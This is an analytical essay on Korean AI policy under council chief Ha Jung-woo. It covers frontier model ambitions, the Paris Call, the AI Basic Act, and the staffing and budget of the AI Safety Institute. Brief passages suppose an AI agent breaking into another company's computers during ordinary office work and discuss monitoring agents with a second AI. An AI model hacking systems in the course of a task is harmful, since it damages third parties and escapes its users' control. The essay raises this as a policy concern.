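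He filled in the reasoning at his first press conference at the Council, in the exchange that 최 and 안 published. Models like Mythos are good at hacking, which makes governments more likely to restrict them. Companies in a country without access then have to work with weaker AI than their competitors abroad, and the gap spreads to almost every industry. He acknowledged that Korea would have no need to develop frontier AI if foreign open models were good enough, but he didn't think they were. (Anyone can download an open model and run it.)

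The June control is good evidence that access can disappear suddenly, but weaker evidence that it will disappear for long, since the control ended within three weeks. Korea has also tried to secure access by agreement. In the same month, it became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). But the partnership doesn't remove Ha's worry, because the American government could still restrict OpenAI's exports.

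Open models are a bigger problem for his case. A foreign government can stop future releases, but it can't take back a model that Korean companies have already downloaded. In a cutoff, Korea would therefore still have advanced AI and would lose only the advantage that the best closed models have over the best open ones. A Korean model would reduce that loss only if it were better than the open models, or if Korea had some other reason not to trust them. Ha's purpose therefore requires a very good national model, which is presumably why he talks about frontier AI and not just Korean AI.

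Ha's comparison with nuclear weapons concerns who controls AI and who may have it, not how much damage it could do, so it is little evidence of his views on catastrophe. The comparison could also support an international agreement on restraint. Most countries, including South Korea, have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and South Korea relies on American protection. A similar agreement for AI would give countries secure access in return for restraint. Ha could answer that nobody has offered Korea such an agreement, and that 18 days in June showed how unreliable informal access is.

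### Is Korea third in frontier AI?

In his October address, Ha said that a little over a year of work on the national foundation model project had brought Korea's frontier AI capability to third place in the world. 김's account of the address gives no ranking, test or other measure to support this. According to 박, the Council made the more modest claim that Korea is chasing the United States and China and competing with a group of countries around third place. Ha also has a stake in his own claim, because he was the president's AI secretary in the project's early months.

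He had sounded less satisfied a few weeks earlier. At the end of August, three teams remained in the project after two rounds of evaluation, and Motif Technologies, which had been eliminated, was disputing the result. Ha was already questioning the project's approach, and he also asked how Korea could narrow the gap with frontier models. 안 reported that Ha said on 8 September that he was not fully satisfied with either round and promised better evaluation methods and criteria. The Korea Times noted growing doubts about whether the models could compete with the world's best and how anyone would use the winners.

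A country can rank third and still be far behind the first two, and that gap matters more to Ha's case than the rank. His argument about access depends on Korea having models that could replace the ones it might lose, and his argument about rules depends on it having models that other governments take seriously. A ranking based on how many models each country releases, or how much it invests, would not show whether Korea has such models.

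The project is also expensive to sustain. Ha said on 8 September that no country except the United States and China could compete in AI by leaving it to private companies. He hopes that a public programme called AI for All will attract users, whose data will improve the models and who will eventually pay for them, so that the state can withdraw. Until then, keeping up the speed he argues for will require public money.

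### Does a say in safety rules require frontier models?

President Emmanuel Macron of France shares Ha's view. On 30 November, having just gathered countries and companies behind a declaration on AI safety, he said that setting the rules required being strong first, according to Sina Finance (2026). France has invested heavily in AI and is home to Mistral, a well-known developer. Governments that know how to build AI can also tell when a company's safety claims are implausible.

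Korea's own history is evidence against this. Macron's declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists the Frontier Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit among the work it builds on. Korea helped bring about those commitments by hosting governments and companies when none of its own models were among the world's best. Hosting has limits, since the companies decide how to keep their promises, but it gave Korea a part in writing rules that other countries cite more than two years later.

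Ha himself pointed to another source of influence in July, when he told the Jeju forum that Korea's strongest advantages in AI were its memory chips, where it leads the world, and its manufacturers' data. AI companies need those chips whether or not Korea has a leading model. If Korea used them to press for safety rules, its exporters would suffer in any dispute, but most kinds of economic pressure also hurt the country applying them.

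Evaluating models could also give Korea influence. At the October seminar, Lee Han-eol, vice president of the company AIM Intelligence, said Korea should be able to evaluate and control models independently while working with other countries. That takes skilled people and access to the models. Building models is one way to train such people, which supports Ha's view that development and safety help each other. But the models don't have to be the best in the world to provide that training.

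So a weaker version of Ha's premise holds. Technical skill helps a country influence safety rules, and a frontier model would probably help more, but Korea has other ways to influence them and has already used one.

### What if every country behind the leaders said the same?

Nearly every country could use Bae's distinction between countries in the lead and countries catching up to argue that it shouldn't slow down. China could say it is behind the United States, and Japan, France or Canada could say they are behind both. If they all sped up while the leaders slowed down, the leaders would see their advantage shrink and speed up again. The slowdown would then fail, even though each country had acted sensibly from its own point of view.

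Ha also hasn't said when Korea would have caught up enough to consider restraint. On 8 September he called the years until at least 2030 the "golden time" for AI competition. If Amodei is right that AI has started to speed up its own development, slowing down would do the most good in those same years.

Ha could reasonably reply that a slowdown by Korea alone would barely change the risk to the world, because the most capable models come from elsewhere. It would also hurt Korea badly, as speakers from Korean industry said at the seminar, and make Koreans more dependent on foreign companies, whose safety practices they can't control. These replies seem right about Korea acting alone, but they don't answer a proposal for several countries to slow down together, since follower countries combined can make a difference even if no single one makes much.

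He could also say that Korea's progress adds less danger than progress at the frontier, because Korea is mostly rebuilding abilities that already exist. That is true of risks that come from the first system of its kind, but less true of misuse, since a second model that can hack as well as Mythos gives criminals another model to steal.

A better answer would be for Korea to keep developing for now but promise to slow down if the leaders in AI do and everyone can verify it. Korea would give up little today, and nobody could accuse it of waiting for others to go first. The promise would also be a way to use the voice Ha says he wants. The accounts of his October address contain no such offer, although nothing he said rules it out.

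### The Paris Call

The declaration that Macron launched on 9 November gave Korea a chance to support safety rules without slowing down. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including hacking, weapons and loss of control. Developers promise to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which would cover accidents like the one in July. The text does not call for limits on how fast any country develops AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement.

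South Korea was not among the first signatories of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes a Korean company. Korea may have signed later. About 20 countries had joined by 30 November, according to Macron, but Sina Finance's report of his remarks doesn't name them.

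Heads of state and government signed the declaration, so Korea's absence from the early lists is better evidence of the government's position than of Ha's. Still, it fits poorly with his October argument. Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed a text on AI safety though neither is near the frontier, and Japan, which is also behind the United States and China, signed within a day of the launch. A signature gives a country only a small say, but Korea did not have to lead in AI to get it.

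Ha's reported remarks from that period were about domestic law. According to ETNews, he told the Council's plenary on 6 November, three days before the Paris Call, that he wanted ministries to base their AI laws on the AI Basic Act so that companies would know what to expect and the public could feel safe.

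## What role does he see for Korea's AI Safety Institute and AI law?

Ha wants every ministry's AI rules to follow one general law, and wants Korea to be able to evaluate AI models itself. He has said almost nothing in public about the AI Safety Institute or the specific duties in the law. The published accounts of his inaugural address, his first press conference, the Council's anniversary event in September and his October address don't include his views on the institute's independence, budget or name, or on whether it should support companies or police them. Most of what is known about the institute's role comes from the science ministry and the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo.

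### The July 2024 seminar

Ha gave his fullest argument about AI law on 31 July 2024, at a National Assembly seminar whose hosts included members of both main parties. He worked for Naver at the time, and Korea had no general law on AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*, he began by saying that AI had changed from a competition between companies to a contest between nations since the end of 2023, and that Korea should view it as a matter of national security. He gave the example of France, whose company Mistral was gaining influence in Africa.

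He therefore urged the Assembly to pass a bill that would promote the AI industry and lay a foundation for trust in AI. He wanted legislators to start from the basics, build the law step by step, and allow for changes in the technology. Since he expected a good law to take a long time, he also suggested quickly passing two separate, narrower laws, one to promote the industry and one to spread AI literacy.

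The suggestion reflects his priorities, because it would have given companies support early and left most of the safety duties for later. His case was reasonable, since detailed rules for the chatbots of 2024 would soon have been outdated, while research funding and lessons in using AI would have been useful anyway. But the plan also suited Naver, which stood to gain from the support and would have had to carry out the duties. Korea didn't need the plan in the end, because it had a combined law within six months.

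### What the AI Basic Act requires

That law, the AI Basic Act, dates from 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Three parts of it matter most for safety.

The AI law's main category is high-impact AI, meaning systems whose use can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, for instance in health care, hiring or lending. Companies that provide these systems have to manage the risks, keep people in charge and explain results as far as they can. The category depends on how a system is used, so a language model can be covered when it screens job applicants but not when it writes advertisements. According to a March 2025 paper from the Center for Free Enterprise, a Korean think tank, businesses welcome the legal certainty but worry that "high-impact" is vague enough to cover a great deal.

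A second set of duties applies to the most advanced models, which the law defines by the amount of computing used to train them. The enforcement decree set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers of models above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and have a system for monitoring and handling accidents.

The third part is the fines, which go up to 30 million won, a trivial sum for any company that can afford such a training run. The government promised not to impose them for at least the first year, so companies face little penalty for breaching their duties until at least January 2027.

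Ha has spoken about how the Act relates to other laws, but has not given a public view on the scope of high-impact AI, the threshold or the delay in fines. He told the Council's November plenary that ministries should build on the Act, and pointed out that members of the current Assembly had proposed 477 AI bills, a monthly rate more than four times the previous Assembly's, according to ETNews. With that many bills, shared definitions would spare companies a lot of confusion, whether the rules are strict or lenient.

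### Do the law's categories fit frontier AI?

Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued at the Council's October seminar that frontier models are becoming more general and less predictable too quickly for either category to manage their risks, as 서 reports. He wants further technical and legal measures.

An AI agent could break into another company's computers while doing ordinary office work. The first category would probably not cover that agent, because office work is not a high-impact use. The computing threshold would apply only if the agent's training used enough computing, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less, for example by training a small model on a large one's output.

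The threshold is still practical because developers know roughly how much computing they will use before they start, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. Computing is therefore a sensible trigger for tests, as in Naver's 2024 framework, but a poor measure of danger. Choi's criticism seems to justify adding a test of what models can do, but it is a less convincing reason to drop the threshold.

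This also affects Ha's plan, because if ministries base their laws on categories that miss frontier AI, all of those laws will have the same gap, though the Assembly could then close it by amending a single law. The outcome depends largely on how the Act is next revised. According to a ZDNet Korea headline of 16 November, the government has promised to revise it to support innovation by companies. The headline appears alongside 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*.

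The Council's planning has also leaned towards growth. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the action plan that the Council and the science ministry issued in February, divides AI policy into twelve areas. One is "AI regulatory innovation", and none has safety in its title, although other areas can include safety measures. Ha was the president's AI secretary at the time. In August he called the plan the Council's greatest achievement, according to 최 and 안.

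### An institute without powers of compulsion

The institute grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. On the first day, ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of cooperating on AI safety science in the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). On the second day, then science minister Lee Jong-ho announced a Korean institute at ETRI, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Britain, the United States and Japan already had such institutes, according to 유, 노 and colleagues.

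The account of the July seminar quotes Nam Cheol-gi, then the ministry's director of AI policy, on the institute, but does not quote Ha on it. Nam called the institute the most important consideration in writing the basic law. He said it would provide technical support for safety and would not be a regulator.

The AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 and has kept to that design. On its website, it lists three offices, for policy and outside cooperation, evaluation, and research, and promises to help Korean AI companies become competitive and expand abroad. In a November 2026 interview, Kim Myung-joo said the institute had evaluated the safety of models in the national foundation model project, helped check AI before Kakao and the National Assembly put it into use, and studied the safety of agents with a Singaporean research body.

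Kim said the institute neither licenses nor blocks model releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. It also can't require companies to show it a model before release. He said companies don't grant access just because evaluators want it, and he hopes to secure it through diplomacy and changes to the rules. The Basic Act gives the science ministry the power to investigate companies and order corrections.

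Companies may be more open with a body that can't punish them, which is the best argument for keeping the institute out of regulation. But a company with something to hide can refuse, and Kim's difficulty getting access suggests that goodwill isn't enough. The law could require companies to give the institute access to the most advanced models before release, without giving it the power to block the release.

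Some of Kim's findings support what Ha argued at Naver. The same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad doesn't show that it is safe in Korea. Kim talks more than Ha about AI acting by itself, though. He warned that agents can harm people who never used them, and he wants a person to approve any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also wants a second AI to monitor the agent, and he wants logs that let investigators work out whether the user or the system was at fault.

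### Six evaluators

The evaluation capacity that Ha called for in October would have to be built up from a small team. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports that the evaluation office has seven people, one of whom works on law and standards, leaving six to test models for hacking ability, dangerous biological knowledge and weak safeguards. Governing-party lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained the figures from the ministry and the institute.

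| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | over 80 |
| United Kingdom | about 200, over 100 of them technical | Not given | about 121.6 |

The staff figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Korean one includes only technical evaluators and the British one includes everyone at the institute. The budgets don't have this mismatch, and Britain's is more than thirteen times Korea's.

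The institute is also short of computing power. It uses five servers with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models), two of them rented. Lee's office says this isn't enough to properly test models with trillions of parameters, or models without safeguards. Kim has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share. It would be cut off from outside networks, so evaluators could run a dangerous agent without risking other people's systems.

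Lee wants to amend the Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, with control over its own budget and hiring. He argues that being inside ETRI makes it hard for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate independently. Another reason for independence is that the institute tests models from a project that the science ministry runs and wants to succeed. Independence alone would not produce more evaluators, but control over hiring might help attract them. Ha has taken no public position on the proposal.

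### Where the money goes

The 2027 budget is a fair test of "speed responsibility", the government's promise to build safeguards as fast as it builds AI. The ministry proposes 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, which has to cover evaluation, red-teaming, deepfakes and ethics. It proposes 6.149 trillion won for performance and infrastructure. That is 224 times as much, up from 36 times in 2024, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026).

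Some of that gap is expected, because chips cost far more than testers, and one purchase of GPU servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. The growth rates are more informative. Spending on performance and infrastructure rises by 116% and spending on safety by 36%, so by this measure the government is not keeping its promise.

Funding was also limited for work on hacking, the danger Ha has stressed most since August. The ministry asked for money to run a new centre for managing software vulnerabilities at the Korea Internet & Security Agency, but the government's budget proposal left it out. Bae, the science minister, blamed competing priorities and said he would try to secure the money in the Assembly, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*. 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) reports that his ministry also promised to announce safety measures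 in December.

Ha bears little blame for the original proposal, which the cabinet approved on 1 September, the day after he took office, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. But the Council can give an opinion on AI spending, and he had three months to argue for changes before the Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, keeping the AI total at 9.4 trillion won. 김's report on the final budget gives no separate amount for the institute, and the accounts of Ha's speeches in those months include no call for more safety funding.

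In his inaugural address, which 안 reported, Ha called the Council the highest "control tower" of Korean AI policy. But Jeon Chang-bae, who heads the AI ethics association that co-hosted the 2024 seminar, says in the headline of his 4 December 2026 interview with Pressian that Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China and needs a control tower that thinks about safety.

### Could Korea evaluate other countries' models?

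Kim has a more ambitious role in mind for the institute. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect their most important AI systems, so a third country might have to do it. Korea would step forward if that happens, he said in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026). He called this only a hope for now, because Korea would first need both frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it. He also thinks AI could eventually come under international controls like those for nuclear weapons, and he wants Korea to be one of the countries discussing sanctions rather than facing them.

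The plan fits Ha's wish for a voice in safety rules, and Kim's first condition resembles Ha's claim that Korea must be able to build well. Britain's experience suggests that the second condition matters more. Kim ranks Britain first in the world at evaluation, and in October Microsoft's Brad Smith named it as the country to lead on international safety standards, as 김 reports. Its institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, most of them from American companies. Britain has Google DeepMind in London, which helps to supply skilled people, but it could start testing without a national champion at the frontier.

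Korea would also have to persuade China that it is neutral despite being an American ally, and technical skill can't guarantee that. Joint evaluations are a more realistic start. Kim told British officials in August that Korea would take an active part if the national institutes worked together. The institute can also test open models without anyone's permission. The immediate obstacle to that is a lack of staff and servers, which Korea can pay for without first catching up with the United States.
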